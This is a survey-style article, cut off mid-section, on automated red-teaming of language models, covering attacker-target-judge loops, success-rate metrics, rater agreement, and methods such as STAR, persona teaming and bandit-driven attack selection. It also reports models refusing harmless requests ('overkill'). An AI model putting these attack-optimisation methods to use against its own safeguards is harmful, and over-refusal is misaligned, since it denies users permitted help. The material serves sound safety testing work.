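# Automated Red-Teaming of Generative Models: Steering the Attacker and Trusting the Labels

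## The parts of an automated red-teaming system

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, so that its owner finds the weak points first. Attacks on generative AI are mostly ordinary text. A tester sends requests and looks for replies that the developer wants to prevent, such as abuse, private data or wrong advice. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In automated red-teaming, other models do most of the writing and reading. One model writes the test inputs, the system under test answers, and a judge, usually a third model, decides whether the answer was a failure.

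The term "red team" comes from war games, though accounts differ on which ones. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces it to American forces who played the enemy in Cold War exercises, with red for the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a Prussian tabletop game of 1812 in which the enemy already had the red pieces. The US National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the idea of extending them to AI. The first red teams for language models were made up of people: employees, outside experts, paid crowdworkers, and over 2,000 volunteers at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023.

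Paying people to write tests is expensive, which limits how many tests they write and how varied the tests are. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) were the first to use one language model to test another on a large scale. They had DeepMind's Gopher model write half a million questions, put each question to a chatbot built on the same 280-billion-parameter model, and ran the replies through a classifier, a smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive text. The classifier marked 18,444 replies (3.7%) as offensive. The human-written comparison set had only 2,598 opening questions. Automated red-teaming still uses this arrangement of a model that writes the tests, a target that replies and a classifier that labels the replies.

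### The loop, step by step

Suppose an online lamp shop puts a chat assistant on its website. The assistant may explain the returns policy and pass customers on to staff, but it must not promise refunds, because only staff can grant them. A similar mistake led to a real small-claims ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot wrongly suggested that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers.

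Before sending any messages, the shop has to decide what it is testing and against whom. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) puts four questions near the top of its list: which artifact the testers are evaluating, what the threat model is, which vulnerability they aim to find, and how they will assess success. A threat model describes what the simulated adversary wants, knows and can access. Here the adversary is a customer who wants money that the shop does not owe, knows only what the website shows, and can use only the chat window. This is black-box access; an attacker with white-box access can also inspect the model's parameters. If the assistant could read emails, the threat model might also include indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email.

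The loop then starts with a goal, the specific failure that an attempt has to produce. "Get the assistant to promise a refund on a lamp bought six weeks ago" is specific enough to check, while "Make the assistant misbehave" is too loose. A tester normally wants many goals, spread over a grid in which each cell is a combination of risk category, use case and kind of user. Models can write the goals too. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to produce long lists of goals, each with its own criterion for success. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) likewise pairs each plain-language goal with a marking rubric.

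The attacker, the model that writes the test inputs, turns the goal into a message. In the lamp shop, it might pose as a polite customer whose lamp has stopped working. The target, the shop's assistant, receives the message like any other and replies.

Suppose the reply is sympathetic and adds that the customer "should have no trouble" getting the money back. To decide whether that is a promise, the shop needs a success criterion, a stated rule for what counts as a failure. It might count any reply that a reasonable customer would take as a commitment. The judge applies that rule, but only approximately. A program that searched for the word "refund" would flag every correct explanation of the returns policy and miss this reply. A language model given the criterion would probably do better on both, but it would be less predictable.

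The right kind of judge depends on the failure. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) uses a language model to grade compliance with a policy, but a simple structural check to detect refusals. *AdversaBench* (2026) uses several model judges, accepts their verdict if it is unanimous, and otherwise sends the case to another model. Even an exact rule can flag replies that are not failures. Perez and colleagues used pattern matching to find telephone numbers in 3,206 of a chatbot's 100,000 replies. Some were helplines that the chatbot had cited correctly, and others were real numbers that it gave out as its own.

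Feedback follows the verdict. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) describes a loop that ends when an attempt succeeds. After a failed attempt, the attacker receives a short diagnosis and the history of earlier attempts, then tries again until it reaches the limit on attempts. In the lamp-shop example, the diagnosis might be that the assistant quoted the 30-day limit, and the attacker would write its next message accordingly. Developers can also use the judge's scores as rewards to train the attacker. Some systems use no feedback. For example, the half-million questions of 2022 came from a single fixed instruction.

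The last part is the log. It should record the goal, message, reply and verdict for every attempt, including failed ones. It should also record the target's settings, since a changed system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can change the replies. If the log keeps only successes, nobody can later work out how often the attacker failed or whether it pursued its goals.

Developers now run such loops routinely. Anthropic has used its open-source tool Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tester supplies written scenarios, and an "auditor" model plays them out with the target. The auditor can simulate tool results or roll the conversation back. A judge model then scores the transcript. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that version 3.0 splits the auditor and the target into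 separate components, so researchers can adjust one without changing the other.

All of this assumes that somebody knows what to look for. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) points out that even with a ready-made classifier for the bad output, rare examples are hard to find, and that language models often fail in ways nobody anticipated or defined. Majumdar and colleagues object more broadly that red-teaming began as a way of questioning a whole plan, while its AI version mostly tests finished models. The lamp shop's real problem might be a badly worded returns page, which no number of messages to the assistant would reveal.

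### Three uses of the results

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an Anthropic study with 324 human attackers, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) tried to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs simultaneously. Each aim requires different things from the attacker and the judge, so a system built for one can work badly for another.

When the goal is to find failures, a single real refund promise is enough. The attacker can favor some kinds of prompts as heavily as the tester likes, as long as it reaches ones nobody has tried. False alarms from the judge are acceptable because a person will read whatever it flags, but a failure it misses is probably lost. Perez and colleagues similarly recommend using inaccurate classifiers to surface candidates, having people or other classifiers confirm them, and lowering the threshold if too many failures slip through. A confirmed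 failure can lead directly to its cause. The same researchers traced one offensive joke to the chatbot's training text, where it occurred 546 times.

Measuring how common failures are is much more demanding. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red-teaming has traditionally supplied qualitative information about weak points, but people increasingly want numbers from it. A failure rate has to refer to a defined population, so their version of a threat model has three components: the true success criterion, a distribution from which the goals are drawn, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. For the lamp shop, the rate among ordinary annoyed customers and the rate among determined fraudsters are separate quantities, and an attacker that repeats whatever worked last time doesn't estimate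 either. The 3.7% from 2022 is limited in the same way, because it describes the questions that one instruction to one model produced, and real users may ask quite different ones. The judge's false alarms and missed failures both matter here, because nobody rereads every reply and the mistakes are included in the total.

When the results become training data, the attacker has to supply harmless requests as well as varied attacks. Otherwise the target can learn to refuse anything that looks like an attack. A lamp-shop assistant that never discusses refunds would be useless, but it would pass every test described so far. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, call this excessive refusal "overkill", as when a model will not explain how to kill a computer process. Ganguli and colleagues saw a similar pattern, in which the models that were hardest to break tended to be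 harmless by being evasive. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which trains attacker and target together, mixes harmful and benign objectives in every batch. The judge for this use also has to label good replies correctly, since each wrong label trains the target slightly towards the wrong behaviour.

### Counting successes and errors

The usual headline figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge marks as successful. Some studies instead report the share of goals with at least one successful attempt. If the lamp shop makes 100 attempts, five for each of 20 goals, and the judge marks 17 of them as successful, spread over nine goals, the ASR is 17% by attempt and 45% by goal.

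Neither figure is the share of attempts that really succeeded. Suppose a careful person who knows the shop's criterion rereads all 100 replies. The numbers are invented.

| | Reply really promised a refund | Reply did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks a failure | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Judge marks no failure | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of attempts that actually make the model fail, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge catches, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly marks as failures, 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of marked failures that are real, 8 of 17, or about 47%. More than half of the judge's flags are wrong, despite its high TPR and low FPR, because harmless replies outnumber real failures nine to one.

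The quantities are tied together:

ASR = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

With the shop's numbers, that is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. If the shop repairs its assistant so that only 2 attempts in 100 really succeed, and keeps the same judge, the ASR falls to about 11% and precision to about 14%. Real failures have dropped by four fifths, but the ASR has dropped by only a third, because most of the attempts it now counts as successes are ones the judge mislabeled.

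In practice, nobody can fill in the columns of such a table without extra work. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the true criterion as an "oracle" to which testers generally have no direct access. People can reread a sample, but the choice of sample matters. If they check only the 17 flagged replies, they can calculate the judge's precision but won't find the two promises it missed.

### How this differs from a fixed benchmark

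A benchmark is a fixed list of inputs with a fixed way of marking the replies, so every model's score at least comes from the same test. In red-teaming, the inputs can depend on the target. The lamp-shop attacker bases its second message on the first reply, so it would have written a different one to another shop's assistant.

An attacker that adapts can find failures that a fixed list of prompts misses. In earlier static evaluations, Anthropic's researchers had found that prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless was an effective safety measure. But when Ganguli and colleagues let people attack models with this kind of prompt freely, the models were not significantly harder to break than models without it. A likely reason is that people change their approach when an attack fails. The models date from 2022, so the result may not hold for current ones.

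This makes results harder to compare. An ASR of 17% for one assistant and 10% for another may reflect differences in the messages sent as much as differences between the assistants. Some methods fall between red-teaming and a fixed benchmark. *AdversaBench* mentions HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which standardise the attacks and the grading. Any red-team log also becomes a benchmark once someone keeps its messages fixed and runs them against the next model.

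The lamp-shop table was also based on the assumption that all 100 messages were about refunds. If 30 of them were instead complaints about delivery, adherence, the share of attempts that pursue their assigned goal, would be 70%, and some cells of the grid might contain no usable attempts. Steerability is how well a tester can direct attempts to chosen cells and cover those cells evenly. Signal quality is how accurately and reliably the labels reflect real failures. A system can have either without the other, so interpreting a red-team result requires first checking both whether the attempts reached the cells the tester chose and whether the labels are correct.

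## Steerability and signal quality in human red-teaming

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) treats steerability and signal quality as parts of the same problem. The Google DeepMind study used only human attackers and judges, but a model that writes or judges attacks can fail in the same two ways.

Testers who choose their own attacks tend to choose familiar or easy ones. In a 2022 Anthropic study, Ganguli and colleagues gave crowdworkers a short list of topics but otherwise let them choose what to try. About 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced 80% of the attacks. Some wrote one insult template and reused it with different words, probably because they were paid per set of conversations. No worker asked for harmful code, although the models' training data included Python. The researchers' own informal testing also found a class of role-play attacks that was missing from the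 dataset. The researchers had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity, and admitted that they did not know how to strike the right balance.

The labels were also not very reliable. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks and rated how successful each had been. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49.

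### How STAR worked

In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot, averaging about 16 turns each. Before each conversation, a program filled in an instruction template with random values for up to five parameters:

- the rule to break, taken from a content safety policy
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
- the use case to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
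- a topic, which the red teamer could choose freely but had to settle on before starting
- the demographic group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes

The groups came from four race labels and three gender labels, used alone or combined, as in "Asian women". The lamp shop could build a similar template from the policy at issue, the kind of customer, and how hard the customer pushes.

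Two annotators then read each conversation, rated whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule (definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not) and wrote down their reasons. Medical professionals rated the medical conversations, and fact-checkers rated those on public discourse. If the red teamer had targeted a demographic group, the annotators normally belonged to that group. When the two ratings were two or more steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both sets of reasons and added a third rating. All three ratings stayed in the data.

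### Measuring steerability

A tester can measure steerability only against a plan that lists cells and the number of attempts for each. Three measurements show how closely the attempts follow the plan.

The first is adherence, or how many of the attempts are on goal. Coverage is the share of cells that receive at least one on-goal attempt. Evenness describes how equally the on-goal attempts are spread over the cells, and it equals the entropy of the spread divided by the highest entropy possible. With *K* cells, and *p* standing for each cell's share of the on-goal attempts:

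Evenness = −Σ *p* ln *p* ÷ ln *K*

An empty cell adds nothing to the sum. The result ranges from 0, when every attempt is in one cell, to 1, when all cells have the same number of attempts.

Suppose the lamp shop wants to test four cells (refunds, deliveries, warranties and discounts) and makes 100 attempts, all of them on goal.

| Attempts per cell | Adherence | Coverage | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
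| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.12 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

In the first row, the entropy is about 0.168 and its maximum, ln 4, is about 1.386, so their ratio is 0.12. The two runs have equal coverage, but the number of attempts also matters. If the assistant wrongly promises a discount in 5% of attempts, the chance of missing the fault is 95% with a single attempt and 28% with 25 independent attempts.

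The calculation should leave out attempts that strayed from their assigned goal. Otherwise an attacker that ignored its instructions and picked cells at random would score close to 1. Evenness still doesn't measure how many attempts were wasted, since a set with 10 usable attempts out of 25 in every cell also scores 1. A shop that deliberately puts half its attempts into refunds, where mistakes cost the most, should compare the result with that plan, not an equal split.

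Steerability is easy to confuse with diversity, effectiveness and realism, which are also good qualities in an attacker. Twenty-five rewordings of one refund request would fill their cell as planned but have almost no diversity. An attacker that pursues every assigned goal and never succeeds is steerable, but either it is ineffective or the assistant is very good at resisting attacks. A steerable attacker can also pursue its goals in ways that no customer would try, which makes the results less realistic.

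### What the instructions changed

To see which topics the STAR conversations covered, the researchers compared them with the Anthropic attacks, attacks from the 2023 DEF CON event, and real conversations that users had flagged for bad behaviour. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source, converted them into numerical representations of their content, grouped these into 20 clusters and labelled the clusters by hand.

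The clusters labelled as gender and race bias and as racism contain 42% of the STAR conversations, against 6% of Anthropic's and 3% of DEF CON's. STAR's instructions had asked for those subjects. In the open-ended groups, Anthropic's participants focused mostly on crime, malicious requests and sexual fiction, and DEF CON's on passwords, personal data and questions about how the model was trained. This is good evidence that the instructions influenced which subjects people chose. The evidence would be stronger if Weidinger and colleagues had also run an open-ended group against the same chatbot. As they acknowledge, they relied on older datasets, which come from other models and other recruits.

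By the same counts, STAR's attacks were spread less evenly across the 20 clusters, with an evenness score of about 0.76, compared with 0.79 for Anthropic and 0.85 for DEF CON. But these clusters were not the cells STAR set out to fill. Its attacks were spread fairly evenly across its race and gender groups, with shortfalls for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men because the researchers could not recruit enough people from those groups. An evenness score therefore means little without a list of the cells it covers, and the tester has to fix that list before looking at the results.

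Adherence is harder to judge because the study does not report it, but it may have been well below 100%. When red teamers attacked a group they belonged to, the model broke some rule in 41% of conversations but broke the assigned rule in only 26%. This gap is weak evidence, because a red teamer can faithfully pursue the assigned rule and get the model to break a different one by accident.

None of the three red-teaming datasets closely resembled the conversations that real users had flagged. About 30% of the flagged conversations were in a cluster on advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of STAR's conversations and an even smaller share of the other two datasets. Part of the difference may be due to style, since the clustering also reflects how people and models write.

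### The claim of "no increased cost"

In their abstract, Weidinger and colleagues promise more detailed insight into failures "at no increased cost". They base this on the random assignment. Every conversation has a value for each parameter that applies to it, so a researcher can sort the same 8,360 conversations by rule, use case or level of adversariality without collecting more.

The same conversations can cover several parameters as long as the researcher looks at one parameter at a time. If the researcher wants at least 100 conversations for every value, four race labels need 400 conversations, and the same 400 can provide 200 for each of two genders. But getting 100 for every combination of race and gender takes 800. According to the study, an extra parameter leaves the required number unchanged only if it is not expected to interact meaningfully with the others.

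Yet its most specific finding about the chatbot is an interaction between race and gender. The chatbot was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, which totals for race or gender alone would not have shown. Adding race-and-gender combinations to a statistical model that already included race and gender separately improved the fit (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes).

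The recorded hours don't show how much extra work STAR's method requires. STAR took 3,236 hours of participants' time, or about 23 minutes per conversation, split evenly between attacking and judging. The Anthropic workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, but most of theirs lasted one to four turns, and reviewers reread only a small sample. A fair test would give the same people the same chatbot with and without the parameters, but nobody ran one. The instructions themselves plausibly add almost no work, since a program fills them in, but finding medical professionals, fact-checkers and matched raters surely adds some.

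### Accuracy and agreement

Signal quality includes both accuracy and agreement between raters. The true and false positive rates in the lamp-shop table measure accuracy, while agreement is how consistently different raters label the same reply. If two employees both treat any mention of refunds as a promise, they will agree with each other but mislabel replies that mention refunds without promising one.

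Disagreement between raters limits how accurate their labels can be. If two raters give different yes-or-no labels to 20 of 100 replies, and each reply has one right answer, they have made at least 20 mistakes between them.

STAR measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.50 for ratings on the four-point scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no ratings. These values are in the same range as the 2022 figures, although the statistic and the conversations differ, so STAR's method did not clearly make raters more consistent. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of only 0.24 for DICES, a set of chatbot conversations each rated for safety by 123 people.

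The main evidence about signal quality comes from matching raters to the targeted group. For the hate speech and stereotype rules, the researchers also had people outside that group rate some of the conversations.

| Share rated "definitely" or "probably" broken | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

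The study's text gives the combined out-group figure as 30%, but this table gives 39% and another in the appendix gives 38%. Even those look slightly wrong, since a combined rate should not be lower than the rate for any single rule. The safest reading seems to be a gap of about five percentage points, nearly all of it from hate speech. Only 17% of the conversations had both in-group and out-group raters, so the comparison is mostly between different conversations.

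Weidinger and colleagues describe the in-group ratings as more sensitive. That may be right, but in-group raters may also have had a lower threshold for objecting, and without a criterion independent of the raters, nobody can tell a higher true positive rate from a higher false positive rate. The raters' written reasons suggest that the groups were partly applying different standards. In-group raters objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while out-group raters objected more often when the chatbot did not challenge a user's offensive remark and were more willing to accept a disclaimer as a defence.

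The researchers would give priority to the people the speech is about, because they know the stereotypes and would suffer the harm. That is a reasonable way to decide whose judgement should define the criterion, but it is a decision about values, and the experiment could not have shown it to be accurate.

Matching red teamers to the group they attacked made no detectable difference to their success rate. They got the model to break the targeted rule in 26% of conversations when they attacked their own group and in 29% when they attacked another (p = 0.30). The researchers had hoped that in-group attackers would write more realistic attacks, but success rates don't measure realism.

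Arbitration has less evidence behind it. The researchers read a sample of the arbitrators' explanations and found that most weighed both annotators' arguments rather than simply picking a side, but they did not measure whether the final labels became more accurate. The trigger also misses cases where one annotator chooses "probably broke the rule" and the other chooses "probably didn't". These ratings are only one step apart, so the case never reaches an arbitrator, even though the annotators disagree about the verdict.

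### When disagreement is information

Averaging the ratings or taking a majority vote treats every disagreement as noise. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement that call for different remedies. Some raters misunderstand the task and need better training. Some read an ambiguous rule differently, and the rule needs rewriting. Others understand the rule but have different values, and neither training nor rewriting will make them agree.

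The researchers fitted a simple set of rules to each rater's labels in DICES and compared it with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the *user* had said something harmful, although the task was to rate the chatbot's reply. Others marked replies as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The experts had accepted these replies, and the policy did not clearly address them. Groups of raters also differed. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot eventually replied with kind words about the wonders of nature. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

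STAR contains the same mixture. Its raters disagreed about whether a story that plays on a stereotype promotes it, and about whether the chatbot is to blame when an attacker tricks it. A clearer rule could have settled both questions for the purpose of labelling, but Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a rule often requires choosing between values.

Some disagreement between raters does not reflect their values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical dangerous content drew harm ratings up to 100 points apart when only the wording changed. A simple check is to show each rater the same content twice in different words. If a rater's two answers differ that much, a gap between that rater and another is weak evidence of a difference in perspective.

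Demographics may also explain less than STAR's design implies. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* found that rater demographics only weakly predicted the safety ratings in DICES, despite the low agreement among its raters, but strongly predicted ratings in a larger dataset on toxic language. Demographic matching probably matters most for content about a particular group.

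*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated panels with different members rating image generators and found that South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged for bias 24 to 28 prompt-and-image pairs that other raters marked as safe. Real evaluations often use three to five raters per item, so a majority vote could easily erase those flags.

The wording of the question also matters. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), raters agreed more about whether an image would harm other people than about whether it would harm them personally (0.66 against 0.57 on the study's agreement score). *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multicultural benchmark, has regional raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so a reply that is tactless but harmless doesn't have to count as a safety failure. The lamp shop could likewise ask separately whether a reply was rude and whether it promised a refund.

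### From human attackers to models

STAR's instruction template works almost unchanged for a model attacker. A program can fill in the parameters, log them with each attempt and sort the results. The researchers limited the template to five parameters because people can only keep so much in mind. A model can accept many more, but it may ignore some without warning, so the tester still has to measure how well it follows them.

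In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions written for people in five red-teaming exercises, revised them to name three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, and gave them to one model attacker to use against five targets. In their statistical model, changing the named harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target. A low count of failures in one cell therefore partly reflects the wording of the instructions, which takes almost no effort to change when the attacker is a model. The experiment had no human participants and a single model as judge, so it does not show how much human red teamers would respond to the same changes.

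A tester can tell an attacker model to write as a member of some group, but this persona adds only a description, not lived experience. Similar instructions have had mixed results when models act as raters. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, gave models demographic identities for rating hate speech and found that they did not consistently reproduce the disagreements between groups or the greater sensitivity of in-group raters. Researchers at MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, found that such identities made models less confident without bringing them closer to human labels. By contrast, *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes conditions in which a model estimates a group's judgement better than human annotators do, even those who belong to the group. A tester who wants the group's own judgement can still send the target model's replies to human raters from that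 group, whether a person or a model wrote the attacks.

Arbitration is easy to replicate with three models but hard to make worthwhile. If all three share a blind spot, the third will repeat the mistake of the first two. Models do disagree somewhat. Each pair of the five that Oesterling and colleagues compared gave conflicting safety labels to between 10% and 20% of the samples. But STAR's arbitrators also relied on the annotators' written reasons, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its label. People misreport their reasons too, so human arbitration does not entirely remove this problem.

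## Steering an attacker with instructions and archives

The simplest way to direct a model attacker is to write the chosen cell into its instructions, as STAR's template did for people. Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *AART*, had a language model write the template's contents as well. They imagined a writing tool with users all over the world, whose developers mainly wanted to stop it from giving out dangerous or illegal information. Their method has four steps:

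1. A model lists possible values for each parameter. Here these were dangerous activities, kinds of text (such as blogs or speeches) and regions of the world.
2. The developers remove values that don't matter for their product and decide how many prompts they want for each of the rest.
3. For each dangerous activity, a program draws three kinds of text and three regions at random and asks the model for test prompts that combine them. The model labels each prompt with its region and kind of text and explains why it fits.
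4. The developers use the labels to see how evenly the prompts cover the grid.

The researchers left the lists unedited in step 2 to show the full range of output. The results support their view that human review is critical in real use. The list of dangerous activities included circuses and landfills, and one "kind of text" was a leftover sentence the model had written to introduce more examples.

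The researchers checked adherence by reading 120 of the 3,269 prompts. The activity appeared in 99.2% of them and the region in 96.7%, but only 85.0% made sensible use of one of the kinds of text. These percentages may not hold for the whole set, because the researchers chose half the sample for containing certain keywords. Whether a prompt mentions an activity is also a weaker test than whether it pursues a goal, since a request for a poem about hate crimes in Polynesia could be innocent.

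Coverage was uneven. Five regions accounted for 53.4% of regional keywords, and 13 kinds of text appeared in only one prompt each. One likely reason is that the program gave the model three values at a time to choose from. A tester who wants even coverage should probably supply one value per parameter and count the results. Radharapu and colleagues evaluated only the prompts and gave no failure rate for a target, so their study doesn't show how this kind of steering affects an attack's success.

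### Personas and wording

A tester can also tell the attacker who to pretend to be. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added this to RainbowPlus, a program that repeatedly rewrites a set of starting prompts to fit a risk category and an attack style. The researchers described two "expert" attackers and two ordinary users, and a model rewrote each prompt as that person might phrase it. In another version, the model invented a persona to suit the prompt. The model then scored how well the new persona and the current one matched the prompt, and the program kept the better match.

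Each row below covers 2,000 rewritten prompts. The diversity score is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Method | Success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 0.61 |
| With a political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| With a historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| With a stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| With a yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| With invented experts | 23% | 0.62 |
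| With invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 |

The two fixed experts raised the success rate but made the prompts more repetitive. Invented personas raised it without making them more repetitive. When the researchers removed RainbowPlus's own rewriting and used only invented ordinary users, the success rate fell to 8%. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, so the larger differences are more informative than the two-point ones. The researchers suggest human annotation as a next step.

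It is less clear that the personas controlled what kind of user the prompts seemed to come from. Deng and colleagues think the historical revisionist persona did well because it moved requests into earlier eras, which resembles an attack style that RainbowPlus already used. If so, the persona mostly added more of that style. Deng and colleagues did not design the personas to imitate realistically how such people would attack, and they warn that the results can be stereotypical.

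The wording of instructions can also matter, even when no one has listed it as a parameter. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. They ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined the harm or included worked examples, while others left everything to the attacker. Many reports included none of their instructions.

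The researchers tested 45 sets of such instructions, one for each combination of template, named harm and level of detail. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set, and each prompt went to all five targets. The first drafts failed, so the attacker revised them using PAIR, an existing method that rewrites a prompt based on the target's replies. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results.

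| Harm named in the instructions | Broad category | Subcategory | Specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for two of the harms, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions succeeded most often. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, success for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broad category to about 5% at both narrower levels. The researchers attribute this to naming a severe danger, which triggers refusals, while a vaguer request gets through. If a grid describes one cell broadly and another in detail, their success rates may differ for that reason alone.

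Short and long instructions also did better than medium ones (18.0% and 19.2%, against 14.9%). Templates with worked examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Templates that defined the harm succeeded less often (15.1%, against 18.7% for the others). These results are weaker evidence than the ones on detail, because the researchers did not vary these features separately. With only five templates, nobody can separate the effect of examples from the effect of anything else the templates with examples share.

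The researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a frontier model, first as attacker and then as target. Still, level of detail, length, examples and definitions together explained only about 6% of the variation in their statistical model. Adding the target, the harm and the template raised this to about 10%. A tester should therefore keep the wording constant across cells and publish it, as Feffer and colleagues recommend. But they shouldn't expect better wording to fix an attacker that rarely succeeds.

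### Learning which instructions to try

In the methods so far, the tester chooses what goes into the instructions before seeing any results. WildTeaming, an earlier method, instead randomly combines items from a collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics. With one request and one tactic per instruction, there are about 672 million possible pairs. Random selection produces a wide variety of attacks, but it makes no use of earlier successes.

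Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, replaced the random choice with a contextual bandit, a program that learns from experience which options tend to pay off. The Capital One researchers ran 10,000 trials against each target. Each trial worked as follows:

1. The program draws 500 random pairs of a request and a tactic.
2. A small neural network estimates how likely each pair is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is.
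3. The program draws a random score for each pair from a bell curve with that average and spread, and picks the pair with the highest score.
4. The attacker writes an attack from the chosen pair. If a classifier finds the attack off topic, the program starts again with another choice.
5. The target replies, the judge labels the reply, and the network learns from the label. A pair that has succeeded can't be used again.

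The random scores in step 3 keep the program from settling too early on whatever worked first. Suppose a familiar pair has an estimate of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The unfamiliar pair will get the higher score about 31% of the time. A single setting controls the spread of the scores. The researchers compared a cautious version, which explores widely, with an aggressive one, which concentrates on what has worked.

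Against Llama-3-70B, the results were:

| Method | Successful attacks | Success rate | Different requests among them | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 876 | 8.8% | 864 | 0.26 |
| Cautious bandit | 1,552 | 15.5% | 1,321 | 0.27 |
| Aggressive bandit | 4,500 | 45.0% | 1,052 | 0.35 |

The aggressive bandit had the most successes, but it used each successful request more than four times on average. The cautious bandit found more distinct requests than either of the others, and its attacks were hardly more alike than random ones. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reported that the system more than doubled the success rate of random choice, but only the aggressive version did.

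The setting controls how strongly the program concentrates but not on which topics, so a safety team can't use it to request 50 attempts on fraud and 50 on privacy. The program is also limited by the quality of its judge, Llama Guard 2, which supplied both the lessons it learned from and the final count. The off-topic filter keeps the attacker to its request only when the classifier detects that it has strayed.

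Zymet and colleagues also tested a more steerable version, in which the bandit had to pursue each of 400 goals from the HarmBench benchmark and could choose only the tactic. A different classifier checked whether the reply matched the assigned goal. The system succeeded on 93.4% of the goals against Llama-3-70B, but it had up to 150 attempts at each one. An attack with a 2% chance of success would work at least once in 150 independent attempts about 95% of the time. The result shows that the system can usually reach an assigned goal within 150 attempts, but it is weak evidence of how often a single attempt works.

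### Keeping the best attempt in each cell

An archive stores the best prompt found so far for each cell of a grid, and the search uses the stored prompts as starting points for new ones. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea for red-teaming from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search method. For each cell *z*, the search looks for the prompt *x* with the highest *f*(*x*) among those with *d*(*x*) = *z*, where *d*(*x*) is the cell that *x* belongs to and *f*(*x*) is how well it works.

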